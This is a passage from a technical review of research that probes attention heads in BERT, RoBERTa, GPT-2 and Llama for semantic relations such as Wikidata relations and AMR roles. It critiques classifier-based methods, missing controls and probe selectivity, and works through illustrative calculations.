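Chizhikova and colleagues suggest that the types of the two entities partly explain how relations group together. The second entity of "date of birth" and "date of death" is always a date, while father, mother, spouse and child all link people. Heads that process dates differently from names would help produce these clusters, even if none responded to the relation itself. They also suggest that the type of sentence construction that usually expresses a relation may play a part, but leave this for later work.

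In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained BERT to identify 80 relations from Wikidata. It was right 91.3% of the time with the whole sentence and still 78.1% of the time with only the two entities' names. On another dataset, TACRED, replacing the names with types such as "person" hardly changed the F1 (0.683 with names, 0.686 with types), so Peng and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information in names is about type. But without the rest of the sentence, BERT did much better with names than with types (0.466 against 0.277), so names must also carry other useful information. BERT may also remember some facts about the entities from its original training.

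These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.863, because Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT and used different data. But the figures show that an accurate classifier may need very little information about how a sentence connects two entities, and almost none if it also has the relation word.

A sentence that names two countries and their capitals would help distinguish between these explanations. In "Moscow is the capital of Russia and Paris is the capital of France", the triplet France, Moscow and "capital" has the right types of entity and the right relation word, but it is false. A classifier that relied only on words and types would accept it. Chizhikova and colleagues' random negative examples would rarely include such a triplet, so the accuracy of 0.902 is weak evidence that their classifier would reject it.

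## Abstract Meaning Representation: heads that detect a relation but not its type

In 2024, Charpentier and colleagues trained a classifier to identify Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) relations using only the attention between the two related words. It therefore couldn't rely on a third word, such as "capital", as Chizhikova and colleagues' classifier may have done with Wikidata relations. Charpentier and colleagues' classifier did moderately well with RoBERTa and less well with GPT-2. They also point to a few heads that shift the odds that two words are related at all, but they name no head that responds to one type of relation.

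### One graph for four wordings

An AMR graph has a node for each concept in a sentence and a labelled arrow for each relation. The graph for "The bears invaded Sicily" has a node called "invade-01", which stands for one sense of the verb in PropBank. An ARG0 arrow leads from it to "bear", and an ARG1 arrow leads to a place with the name "Sicily". Charpentier and colleagues list four wordings that share this graph, although the grammar differs each time:

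| Wording | Grammatical role of "bears" | Grammatical role of "Sicily" |
|---|---|---|
| The bears invaded Sicily | Subject | Object |
| The bears' invasion of Sicily | Possessive | Phrase with "of" |
| The invasion of Sicily by the bears | Phrase with "by" | Phrase with "of" |
| The invasion of the bears in Sicily | Phrase with "of" | Phrase with "in" |

A head that linked verbs to their subjects would find the bears only in the first wording. Even the preposition does not identify the role, since "of" can introduce either the invader or the invaded. In principle, AMR labels are therefore a better test for semantic heads than dependency labels.

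The meaning of each numbered role depends on the verb sense. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of "describe-01". In "She described the plan as a failure", "she" would be its ARG0, "the plan" its ARG1 and "a failure" its ARG2. But for "responsible-41", ARG2 is the work that someone is responsible for. AMR has about 100 relations in all.

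In real text, AMR often follows the grammar closely. Szubert, Lopez and Schneider (2018), in *A Structured Syntax-Semantics Interface for English-AMR Alignment*, matched AMR graphs to dependency graphs by hand for 200 sentences. Of the 1,861 matches that involved more than single words and concepts, 1,046 (56%) paired one AMR arrow with one dependency. But two thirds of the sentences had at least one complex mismatch. These often came from names, coordination or words that AMR splits into several concepts, such as "investor", which becomes a person and the act of investing.

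Charpentier and colleagues probably removed many of these harder cases when they selected their data. They started from 59,255 sentences with automatic alignments between words and graphs, and kept a word only if it matched a single node and a single token. They would have dropped "Sicily" because AMR uses several nodes for a name, so their own example would contribute at most the link between "invaded" and "bears". They also left out AMR's coordination relations. The remaining pairs are probably closer to ordinary grammar than AMR as a whole.

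### Scores before the softmax

The classifier takes as input the dot products of queries and keys, before the softmax converts them to attention weights. In the worked example with "Dogs chase small cats", the product for "chase" and "cats" was 6 and the attention weight was 0.64. If another word with a product of 10 joined the sentence and the other vectors stayed the same, the weight on "cats" would fall to 0.11, but the product would still be 6.

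Products show how well two words match even when a separator token takes most of the attention. But they also contain information that makes no difference to the model. Adding 5 to every product in a row leaves the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences within the row. If a head's products were generally higher in the rows for verbs, a classifier could use this to recognise verbs, even though it wouldn't affect where the head attends. A high score therefore shows that queries and keys carry information about relations, but not that heads attend to related words.

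### Separating relations without labels

Charpentier and colleagues first applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most across word pairs, without using the labels. For RoBERTa, four components accounted for about 52% of the variance. The researchers then plotted ten relations, along with random pairs of words from the same graph with no arrow between them.

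The second component alone visibly separated ARG0, ARG1, condition, location, time and unrelated pairs, though all of them overlapped. ARG0 and ARG1 were the furthest apart, but ARG1 was hard to distinguish from ARG2. For GPT-2, four components accounted for more of the variance (70%) but separated the relations less well. Much of the variation in these scores evidently has little to do with the type of relation.

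The separation of ARG0 from ARG1 may reflect word order rather than a distinction between agents and patients. In an active English sentence, the agent usually comes before the verb and the patient after it, so scores that depend on word order would also separate the two roles.

### Naming the relation

The main experiment used a logistic classifier trained on 375,335 word pairs from RoBERTa. Each pair has 288 scores, one per head in each direction. The classifier sorted pairs into 18 classes, including "no relation" and a class for rare relations. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62, compared with about 0.06 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the classifier identifies correctly, averaged across classes.

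The table shows F1 scores for eleven of the classes. The last column is for a modified GPT-2.

| Class | Share of pairs (%) | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | GPT-2, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARG1 | 33 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| No relation | 17 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| ARG0 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Modifier | 12 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| ARG2 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Time | 3 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
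| Quantity | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Degree | 1 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Location | 1 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Topic | 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ARG3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

These scores depend heavily on how common each class is. Labelling every pair ARG1 would give an F1 of 0.50 for that class, so RoBERTa's 0.63 is a modest improvement, whereas labelling every pair ARG3 would give only 0.02 for ARG3. If a class made up 1% of the data, a classifier that found 62% of its true cases and wrongly assigned 5% of the other pairs to it would have an F1 of 0.19. The low scores for topic and ARG3 therefore don't show that attention lacks the information. Charpentier and colleagues add that ARG3 and ARG4 cover a mixture of prices, instruments, reasons and locations, which would make them hard to learn from any input.

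The high scores for time, quantity and degree are more surprising, since these relations are rare. However, each is often expressed by a small group of words, such as "yesterday" or "now" for time, numbers for quantity, and "very" or "more" for degree. The classifier may have learned to recognise these words.

### One direction or two

GPT-2 predicts the next word, so its heads let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The bears invaded Sicily", "invaded" can attend to "bears" but not vice versa. This leaves 144 scores per pair, and balanced accuracy was 0.44. To test whether the missing direction explained the low accuracy, Charpentier and colleagues changed the code to output the products that GPT-2 normally masks. Accuracy rose to 0.56, closing two thirds of the gap with RoBERTa.

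They conclude that one-directional attention makes semantic relations harder to detect. But the masked products never affect GPT-2's output, so training could not have optimised them directly. If they help a classifier, it is because the vectors used to compute them contain information about the words. This is a good reason not to treat the classifier's accuracy as a measure of what attention does in the model.

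Part of the gain may also come from how the inputs are arranged. When both directions are available, the researchers sort the scores by the direction of the AMR arrow, which identifies the predicate for the classifier. When only one direction is available, the scores always run from the later word to the earlier one, and the classifier apparently isn't given this information. This matters a good deal for ARG0 and ARG1, because they tend to fall on opposite sides of the verb.

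A follow-up, *Alignements entre attention et sémantique dans des modèles de langues pré-entraînés* (Charpentier, Cugliari Duhalde and Guille, 2025), compared more models and no longer gave the classifier the arrow's direction. It also replaced most of the numbered roles with clearer ones, such as agent and patient, and tried a second classifier that uses attention between other words in the sentence. For the link between "think" and "mother" in "think about your mother", for example, this classifier can use attention to and from "about". The table gives balanced accuracy on 15 relations.

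| Model | Attention | Heads | The two words only (%) | Whole sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | One direction | 144 | 49.9 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | Both directions | 144 | 54.5 | 69.7 |
| ModernBERT-base | Both directions | 264 | 58.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama 1B | One direction | 512 | 62.5 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3B | One direction | 672 | 62.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama 8B | One direction | 1,024 | 64.4 | 66.0 |

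With only the two words, all three Llama models beat both bidirectional models, perhaps because the Llama models have more heads for the classifier to combine. With the whole sentence, RoBERTa comes first and Llama 3B second in the paper's results, although its text describes RoBERTa and ModernBERT as the top two. The main evidence for bidirectional attention is therefore RoBERTa's lead over GPT-2, which has as many heads but was trained on a different task.

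RoBERTa's score rose 15 points when the classifier could use the rest of the sentence, and fell back by the same amount when the researchers removed the layers that combine information across word pairs. Much of the evidence about a relation therefore lies outside the attention between the two related words. Some of the useful words are prepositions, so the classifier may be reconstructing the sentence's grammar.

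One-directional models can have a head that follows a grammatical role. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) identifies a "subject" head in the smallest GPT-2 and another in RoBERTa-large. On average, 52% of the verb's attention goes to its subject in the GPT-2 head and 68% in the RoBERTa-large head, though RoBERTa-large is much bigger. The same GPT-2 showed no clear sensitivity to argument roles in two other tests, so a good subject head does not guarantee that a model handles roles well.

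### The heads that matter to the classifier

To see which heads contribute, Charpentier and colleagues examined the multipliers of the 2024 classifier for RoBERTa. For any relation *r*, the odds against "no relation" follow

log(P(r) / P(none)) = (bᵣ − b₀) + Σₖ (wᵣₖ − w₀ₖ)xₖ

where the xₖ are the 288 scores, and b₀ and w₀ₖ belong to the "no relation" class. If the difference wᵣₖ − w₀ₖ is 0.7 for some head, raising that head's score by 1 doubles the odds of *r*.

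Charpentier and colleagues found two heads, H5L8 and H3L9, in which a higher score from the predicate to the participant makes all 17 relation classes more likely relative to no relation. In three more heads, H3L4, H1L6 and H2L3, a higher score from the participant to the predicate makes every relation less likely. They call these five heads "specialized in determining a semantic relation, or absence thereof".

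This is specialisation in detecting whether two words are related, which is close to the opposite of selectivity for a type of relation. A head selective for agents should raise the odds of ARG0 and leave those of time and location roughly unchanged, but H5L8 raises all three.

The pattern is weak evidence even of general relation detection. It requires only that the multiplier for "no relation" be the highest or lowest of the 18. If the multipliers were in random order, this would happen for one in nine of the 288 scores, or 32 of them, so five is not a striking number. However, the researchers may have listed only examples, and multipliers in a trained classifier are not random. The paper also doesn't report how large the differences are, or how well any of these heads distinguishes related from unrelated words by itself.

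For every pair of relations, the researchers then identified the heads that most influenced the odds of one relation over the other. These were mostly in the middle layers. Of the top three heads for each pair, 13% were in layer 6, in the direction from participant to predicate, compared with about 4% if they were spread evenly over the 12 layers and two directions. But the researchers group the results by layer, so readers can't tell whether the same few heads separate most pairs or each pair has its own. As with the Wikidata classifier, the multipliers also don't reliably show what each head tracks, because the heads overlap.

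### The missing controls

Charpentier and colleagues compare models and types of classifier, but they don't report results for an untrained model or for a baseline that uses only word distance, parts of speech or the words themselves.

The most serious omission is the distance between the words and their order. Related words tend to be close together, so H5L8 and H3L9 may just favour nearby words, and the main finding about individual heads would then have nothing to do with meaning. The alignment software adds a slight bias because it favours matching neighbouring concepts to nearby words. Blodgett and Schneider (2021), in *Probabilistic, Structure-Aware Algorithms for Improved Variety, Accuracy, and Coverage of AMR Alignments*, found that this preference improved F1 by only 1.2 points, to 94.0, so it can't account for much. A classifier given only the number of words between the pair and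 which came first would show how much of the 0.62 is left to explain.

Parts of speech could account for more of it. A noun and an adjective are likely to be a modifier pair, and a noun and a number a quantity pair. The random unrelated pairs help a little, because both words have to correspond to concepts in the graph, which excludes words like "the". But they don't help to distinguish one relation from another. For that, the researchers would need to compare the classifier with one given only the two parts of speech and another given only the two words.

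The untrained control matters because a model with random weights can reach a substantial score. When Griffiths and Musolesi trained probes to answer questions about semantic roles, their largest model scored an F1 of 44.7 with its trained layers frozen and 26.1 with random layers. Their probes read hidden states and could also adjust the word vectors, so an untrained model might do much worse on attention scores, as Chizhikova and colleagues' untrained model did.

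The data would also allow a more direct test of whether the classifier goes beyond grammar. Researchers could train it on verbs ("the bears invaded") and test it on nouns ("the bears' invasion"). Charpentier and colleagues' sample entry would suit such a test. In "Industrial Innovation", "Industrial" is grammatically an adjective modifying "Innovation", but AMR labels it ARG1, the thing that someone innovates. A classifier that relied on grammar would probably predict "modifier". The published scores don't separate cases like this from ordinary subjects and objects, so they can't show whether RoBERTa's attention still reflects a role when the grammar changes.

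## How a probe can identify relations that no single head tracks

Chizhikova and colleagues' classifier named Wikidata relations accurately, and Charpentier and colleagues' did moderately well on AMR relations, yet neither group found a head dedicated to one type of relation. These results are compatible because a classifier can add up differences too small to notice in any single head, and can combine heads that each respond to several relations. But a classifier trained on all the heads could also make it seem that no dedicated heads exist when they do.

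### Adding up weak signals

As an invented example, suppose that in one head a verb gives its agent an average attention weight of 0.050 and its patient 0.053, each with a standard deviation of 0.010 across sentences. The average weight in a 12-token sentence is 0.083, so some other token nearly always gets more attention than either participant, and the head fails the single-head test for both roles.

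Its weights still contain a little information about which role a word has, because the two averages are *d* = 0.3 standard deviations apart. If the weights follow normal distributions and the roles are equally common, the best rule is to answer "patient" whenever the weight is above the midpoint, 0.0515. The accuracy of this rule is

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. Here Φ(0.15) is 56%, only six points better than guessing.

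Now suppose that a classifier adds up the weights from *N* heads like this one. The difference between the two averages becomes *N* times as large. If the heads vary independently, the standard deviation becomes only √N times as large, because high values in some heads cancel low values in others. The separation, in standard deviations, is therefore

D = N·d / √N = d√N

With 144 heads, D is 0.3 × √144 = 3.6, and the accuracy is Φ(1.8), or 96%. Chizhikova and colleagues' classifier had 864 inputs. If these were independent, the classifier could tell two relations apart 90% of the time even if each input alone could do so only 52% of the time.

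Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*, give the general formula for two equally common classes whose inputs vary and correlate in the same way:

D² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Here δ lists the difference between the two averages in each head, and the matrix Σ contains the heads' variances and covariances. If the heads are independent, D² is the sum of their *d*² values.

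### Correlated heads

Real heads are unlikely to vary independently. In a long sentence, for example, attention has more tokens to go to, so the weights in many heads tend to fall together. Neuroscientists have studied the same problem in groups of neurons that share random variation. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations*, give a formula for *N* equally informative neurons, which applies equally well to heads. If every pair has a correlation of *c* among examples of the same relation, then

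D² = N·d² / (1 + (N − 1)c)

The table shows the best possible accuracy for *d* = 0.3.

| Number of heads | c = 0 (%) | c = 0.01 (%) | c = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 10 | 68 | 68 | 63 |
| 50 | 86 | 81 | 67 |
| 144 | 96 | 88 | 68 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between heads removes most of the benefit of combining them. At that level, 144 heads are about as informative as nine independent ones, and adding more heads could not raise the accuracy above 68%.

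However, this formula assumes that every head gives slightly more weight to patients. If half the heads gave slightly more weight to agents instead, the classifier could subtract one group from the other, and the shared variation would cancel out. With a correlation of 0.1, a classifier using 144 such heads would reach 97% accuracy, slightly more than with independent heads. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke also stress that correlations can be harmful, harmless or helpful, depending on their pattern. A probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't imply that the heads are nearly independent.

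### Combining heads that respond to several relations

A classifier can also do well when each head responds strongly to more than one relation. In this invented example, each head gives a high weight to words in two of the three relations and no weight to unrelated words.

| | Agent | Patient | Place | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head F | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Head G | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
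| Head H | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| F + G − H | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high weight in Head F means the case is either agent or patient, and a low weight means it is one of the other two. If the four cases are equally common, a classifier that reads one head is right half the time, while one that reads all three is always right. This is because F + G − H is high only for agents, and similar sums identify patients and places.

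This arrangement needs far fewer heads than relations. Seven heads, each with a high or low weight, can produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns, enough to give each of the 95 Wikidata relations its own. A linear classifier could then identify every relation, although each head would respond to dozens of them. Gangal and Hovy found that one head was best for six event roles, which suggests that some of BERT's heads respond to several relations, but nobody has shown that their combined patterns identify relations in this way.

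### Why multipliers can't rule out dedicated heads

Chizhikova and colleagues' multipliers can't show that BERT lacks heads specific to one relation. Suppose ten heads have identical attention maps and are all selective for agents. A classifier makes the same predictions whether it gives one head a multiplier of 10 and the others 0, or gives all ten a multiplier of 1.

Training often includes a penalty on the sum of the squared multipliers, to stop the classifier from fitting noise. If ten identical heads have multipliers that add up to 10, the sum of squares is 100 when one head gets all the weight and 10 when they share it equally, so the penalty favours sharing. The multipliers would then suggest that the agent relation is spread over ten heads, even though each head is selective for it. The same thing happens when heads are similar but not identical, except that they share the weight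 less evenly.

Researchers who train linear classifiers on brain scans have the same difficulty. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, list high correlations between inputs among the reasons maps of classifier weights are hard to interpret. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that very different sets of weights can give good predictions, including sets that leave out whole areas of the image.

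A large multiplier can mislead too. Suppose Head J separates agents from patients by 0.3 standard deviations, while Head K has the same average weight for both but a correlation of 0.9 with Head J. The best classifier subtracts 0.9 times Head K's weight from Head J's, which removes much of the noise and raises accuracy from 56% to 63%. Head K gets nearly as large a multiplier as Head J, even though it can't distinguish the roles on its own. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes this effect in brain scans and recommends interpreting only a classifier's accuracy, not its multipliers.

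### Tests that would distinguish the explanations

Measuring accuracy with different sets of heads would be more informative than inspecting multipliers. The simplest way is to train a separate probe on each head for each relation. A probe on a selective head would score well on one relation and no better than the baseline on the others. With 144 heads and 95 relations, researchers would need 13,680 small probes, and about 680 of them would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. They would therefore need to confirm the best heads on fresh data. They should also check that the related word gets a high attention weight, because a probe can also identify a relation from an unusually low one.

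A *sparse probe* uses as few heads as possible. One way to train it is to penalise the sum of the multipliers' absolute values, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. If a relation has a dedicated head, a probe with one or two heads should do about as well as one with all 144. With the weak, independent heads described above, a five-head probe would be right only 63% of the time, and reaching 90% would take 73 heads. But if several heads are almost identical, the choice between them is nearly arbitrary, so a sparse probe shows how many heads are enough but not which ones matter.

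Researchers could also add heads to the probe's inputs one at a time, or remove them, and retrain the probe at each step. Removing a head this way, unlike disabling it, leaves BERT itself unchanged. No single test is enough, as this table of expected results shows.

| Arrangement in the model | Best one-head probe | Probe with a few heads | All-head probe without the best head |
|---|---|---|---|
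| One selective head | Accurate for one relation | Accurate | Much worse |
| Ten copies of a selective head | Accurate for one relation | Accurate | Almost unchanged |
| 144 weak, independent heads | Near chance for every relation | Poor | Almost unchanged |
| Heads F, G and H | Fairly accurate for several relations | Accurate | Almost unchanged |

Removing one head gives the same result in three of the four cases. A sparse probe can also mislead when heads are both weak and correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, a ten-head probe would almost match one that uses all 144 heads (63% accuracy against 68%), even though no head is selective. One-head probes would reveal the lack of selectivity, because each would be right only 56% of the time.

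The nearest precedent added layers to the probe's input instead of heads. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained a series of probes on BERT-large, each with access to the hidden states of one more layer than the last. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, but for relations such as cause and effect, accuracy kept improving across nearly all 24 layers.

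Their probes learned how much weight to give each layer. For many tasks, the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, although most of the improvement in accuracy came from layers 1 to 7. Someone who looked only at the weights would have placed the information much too late in the network.

### Selective probes and selective heads

Hewitt and Liang apply the word "selective" to probes, not heads, and define a probe's selectivity as

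selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

where the control task is the one with random word labels. For their linear probe on ELMo, this is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units is slightly more accurate (97.3%), but it also learns 92.8% of the random labels, so its selectivity is only 4.5. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the model, because it could have come largely from memorising words.

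Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. In ELMo, a linear probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which would help the probe even if the layer doesn't represent parts of speech better.

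A probe can be highly selective in this sense even when no head is selective for any relation. If an all-head probe named 86% of relations correctly but learned only 30% of random labels, its selectivity would be 56 points, even if every head responded to dozens of relations. A head can also be selective when its probe isn't, because a head that responded only to the word "capital" might track "capital of" and no other relation, but a probe could use that head just as easily to learn a random label for the word.

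*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still uses this measure and takes high selectivity to indicate that the model "genuinely encodes" the property. That conclusion is too strong for relations between words, because assigning random labels to words tests whether a probe memorises vocabulary, but not whether it relies on word order or distance.

Other researchers object to the control tasks themselves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting learned 74.5% of the random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another experiment in the paper suggested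 otherwise. Part of the problem is that a word's vector contains information about which word it is, so a high control score may not reflect the probe's own capacity to memorise.

A better control targets the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for probes that might succeed just by recognising a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all the states at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

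The same idea could be used to test whether an attention probe relies on distance. Researchers could shuffle the labels "agent", "patient" and "place" among word pairs that are the same distance apart and in the same order. If a probe did much better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it must be using something besides distance and order, though that might still be only grammar or the words themselves.

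### Semantic roles in hidden states

High probe scores on hidden states are not evidence for semantic heads, though they are sometimes taken as such. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney and colleagues trained probes to label semantic roles. For "Mary pushed John", the probe receives BERT's vectors for "pushed" and "Mary", but no attention weights, and has to label Mary as the agent. With BERT-base, its F1 was 91.3, compared with 75.4 when it used only BERT's word vectors from before any layer had added context.

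The 16-point difference shows that BERT's layers add information about roles to the vectors, but not how they add it. By the last layer, the vector for "Mary" includes contributions from 144 heads and from the small networks after each attention layer. The probe would receive the same vector whether one head had supplied the role or dozens had each supplied part of it.

A model can evidently represent semantic roles without attention heads that specialise in them. Tenney and colleagues reported an F1 of 90.1 on semantic roles for ELMo, about one point below BERT-base. ELMo reads a sentence word by word in both directions and has no attention heads.

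Much of the information the probe needs may also be in nearby tokens. When Tenney and colleagues replaced ELMo's layers with a simple network that saw only two tokens on either side, the network recovered 80–90% of ELMo's performance on core roles such as agent and patient.

### Why a model might spread relations over heads

In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) offers a mathematical reason why a model would benefit from spreading relations over several heads, which the work above does not explain. The reason is based on how many links between items one attention layer can store.

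Adler's model has *m* items, each with a fixed vector of *n* numbers, and a list of which items are linked, such as Moscow to Russia. Given any selection of items, the layer has to find all the linked pairs in it. Adler measures the resources this takes by the total key size, which is the number of heads times the length of each head's keys. Each layer of BERT-base has a total key size of 12 × 64 = 768.

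If there are more items than numbers in each vector, the vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Each one partly resembles many others, and these resemblances produce false matches. Adler's design divides the items among the heads. If a head handles *B* items and has keys of length *k*, the interference is roughly

(B/n) · √(k · log m)

while the score for a true match grows in proportion to *k*. To keep the interference well below the true score, *k* has to grow in proportion to (B/n)² · log m.

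If *h* heads share the items equally, each handles B = m/h of them, so the total key size has to be proportional to

h · (m/(h·n))² · log m = m² · log m / (h·n²)

Doubling the number of heads therefore halves the total key size needed, until each head handles about *n* items. There are then *m/n* heads, and the total is about *m/n* times smaller than for one head. With 6,144 items and vectors of 768 numbers, it is roughly eight times smaller, ignoring constants. Adding more heads beyond this point doesn't help, because their keys can't get much shorter. If *m* is no larger than *n*, the vectors can all be at right angles and a single head is enough.

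Having several heads helps even when every item has only one link, so the benefit does not come from attending to several words at once. Adler confirmed this by training full transformer layers on 6,144 of GPT-2's word vectors, with a task that never required attending to more than one position. With a total key size of 512, layers with several heads came close to perfect accuracy, while those with one head either failed completely or stopped at about 81%.

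The theory makes strong assumptions. It covers only the queries and keys of a single layer. Its main design uses random vectors and takes the highest score from any head, although a version with softmax gives a similar result. The comparison with one head holds within this design, and Adler notes that it doesn't rule out a better single-head design. The links also depend only on which items are present. That suits pairs such as Moscow and Russia better than agents and patients, which depend on sentence structure, unless each combination of word and position counts as a separate item.

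In this theory, a "relation" is a link between two particular items, not a type of link such as "capital of". The design divides the items into blocks of equal size, and the division can be arbitrary. One head could handle Moscow's links and another Paris's, with the "capital of" relation scattered across all the heads. The theory therefore gives a reason to have many heads, but not for each to handle one type of relation.

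## Synonyms, antonyms and facts: the same heads across relations

Some words are related regardless of the sentence they appear in, such as "frigid" and "cold" or "Italy" and "Rome". Serina and colleagues found that almost the same few heads in BERT-base rank highest for seven such relations, including those between synonyms and between drugs and the conditions they treat. They suggest that these heads link words of related meaning in general. That is plausible, but their ranking measures how strongly a head links a word to itself, so it is weak evidence that the same heads identify all seven relations.

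### A head for words in the same field

The idea comes from *On the Behaviour of BERT's Attention for the Classification of Medical Reports*, in which Putelli, Gerevini and colleagues (2022) trained an Italian BERT to classify radiology reports and then inspected its heads. Layer 6, head 10 seemed to follow three rules. It linked a repeated word to its other occurrences. It linked a word that occurred only once to a synonym, an antonym or another word from the same field. If the report contained none of these, the word attended only to itself.

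For a few word pairs, they counted how often the head linked the two words. It linked "left" to "right" in 99.9% of 1,784 cases, "texture" to "parenchyma" (a type of tissue) in 92.5% of 228, and "artery" to "aorta" in 67.7% of 606. However, they chose the pairs after seeing what the head did, and they report no scores for other heads on the same pairs.

A head could behave like this if its attention weights simply rose with the similarity of two word vectors, since a word's best match is another copy of itself. Suppose that in a 14-word sentence, the scores for "frigid" before the softmax are 3 for itself, 2.9 for "cold" and 0 for each of the other twelve words. The softmax then gives weights of 0.40 for "frigid", 0.36 for "cold" and 0.02 for each of the others. Antonyms occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors, so the head would probably link "hot" and "cold" too, and would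 track both synonyms and antonyms without being selective for either.

### Ranking heads by attention to repeated words

To find such heads in English models, Serina and colleagues used a measure they call the *Self Metric*. For each token, it compares the token's attention weights, P, with a target, Q, that puts all the weight on the positions where that same token occurs. In "The earth revolves around the sun", the target for "the" is one half on each "the". The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two:

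distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

The distance is 0 if the weights match the target exactly and 1 if the token gives no weight to any copy of itself. Serina and colleagues average it over all the tokens in a text and rank the heads with the strongest self-links first.

For "frigid" in the example above, the distance is 0.63, and it would be the same if the weight on "cold" went to "it" instead. When a word occurs only once, the metric depends only on the word's attention weight on itself, so a head can rank high without linking any related words. Putelli and colleagues found two such heads in the last layer of the Italian model. In both, nearly every word attended only to itself, even when similar words were present.

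### Strongest links and fixed sentences

The second step extracts each head's strongest links. The algorithm groups a token's attention weights by similarity using mean shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves each value towards the average of its neighbours until the values settle into groups. The weights in the group with the highest average determine the token's links. For "frigid", the weights 0.40 and 0.36 would probably form this group, linking the word to itself and to "cold". The number of links can vary. In an example from the paper, the algorithm links "Italy" to itself, "Rome" and "country". This step is more lenient than the single-head test, which allows only one answer.

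Serina and colleagues made a dataset for each relation by inserting pairs of words into one fixed sentence.

| Relation | Pairs | Example | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 250 | frigid, cold | "… it is X, or, in other words, it is Y" |
| Antonyms | 250 | hot, cold | "You described it as Y, but … I would describe it as X" |
| Capitals | 159 | Italy, Rome | "The country called X has the city of Y as its capital" |
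| Locations | 95 | Catalonia, Spain | "X is a place of great fame and … in the country of Y" |
| Belongs to | 220 | champagne, wine | "As we all know X belongs to the bigger category of Y" |
| Part of | 260 | Torah, Bible | "It has been proven that X is a specific part of Y" |
| Medicine | 100 | aspirin, inflammation | "The medicine X is commonly used for the treatment of Y …" |

In uncased BERT, layer 3, head 7 ranks first on the Self Metric for six of the seven relations. The exception is "belongs to", where it comes second to layer 12, head 9. Only six different heads appear in the top-five lists for the seven relations. In cased BERT the leading heads also vary little between relations, but their head numbers differ from those in the uncased model. Serina and colleagues attribute this difference to randomness in training.

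They then took the 20 highest-ranked heads and counted a pair as found if at least one of these heads linked its two words. The table compares these 20 heads with all 144.

| Relation | Uncased, top 20 | Uncased, all 144 | Cased, top 20 | Cased, all 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Antonyms | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Capitals | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
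| Locations | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Belongs to | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Part of | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Medicine | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.88 |

For the first four relations, the top 20 heads find nearly every pair that all the heads together find. Serina and colleagues conclude that BERT treats a country and its capital like synonyms. They think other heads link drugs to medical conditions, at least in cased BERT. In BlueBERT, a version trained further on medical text, the top 20 heads find 79% of the drug pairs, although all its heads together find no more of them than all of cased BERT's do.

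### What the agreement between relations shows

The rankings would probably have agreed whatever the heads did with the related words, because the Self Metric averages over every token and ten of the twelve words in the capitals sentence are the same each time. The agreement shows that some heads link words to themselves in many different sentences, but it isn't evidence of whether they link Italy to Rome.

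The accuracies do depend on the related words, but any of the 20 heads can supply the link. Suppose that each head linked a word to itself and to one other word, picked at random from the remaining 13 in a sentence of average length. The chance that at least one of the 20 picked the right word would be

1 − (12/13)²⁰ = 80%

which is close to the real scores for synonyms and capitals. The heads clearly don't link words at random, since the top 20 in cased BERT find only a fifth of the drug pairs. But a group score of 0.82 says little about any one head, and the heads that find synonyms may not be the ones that find capitals.

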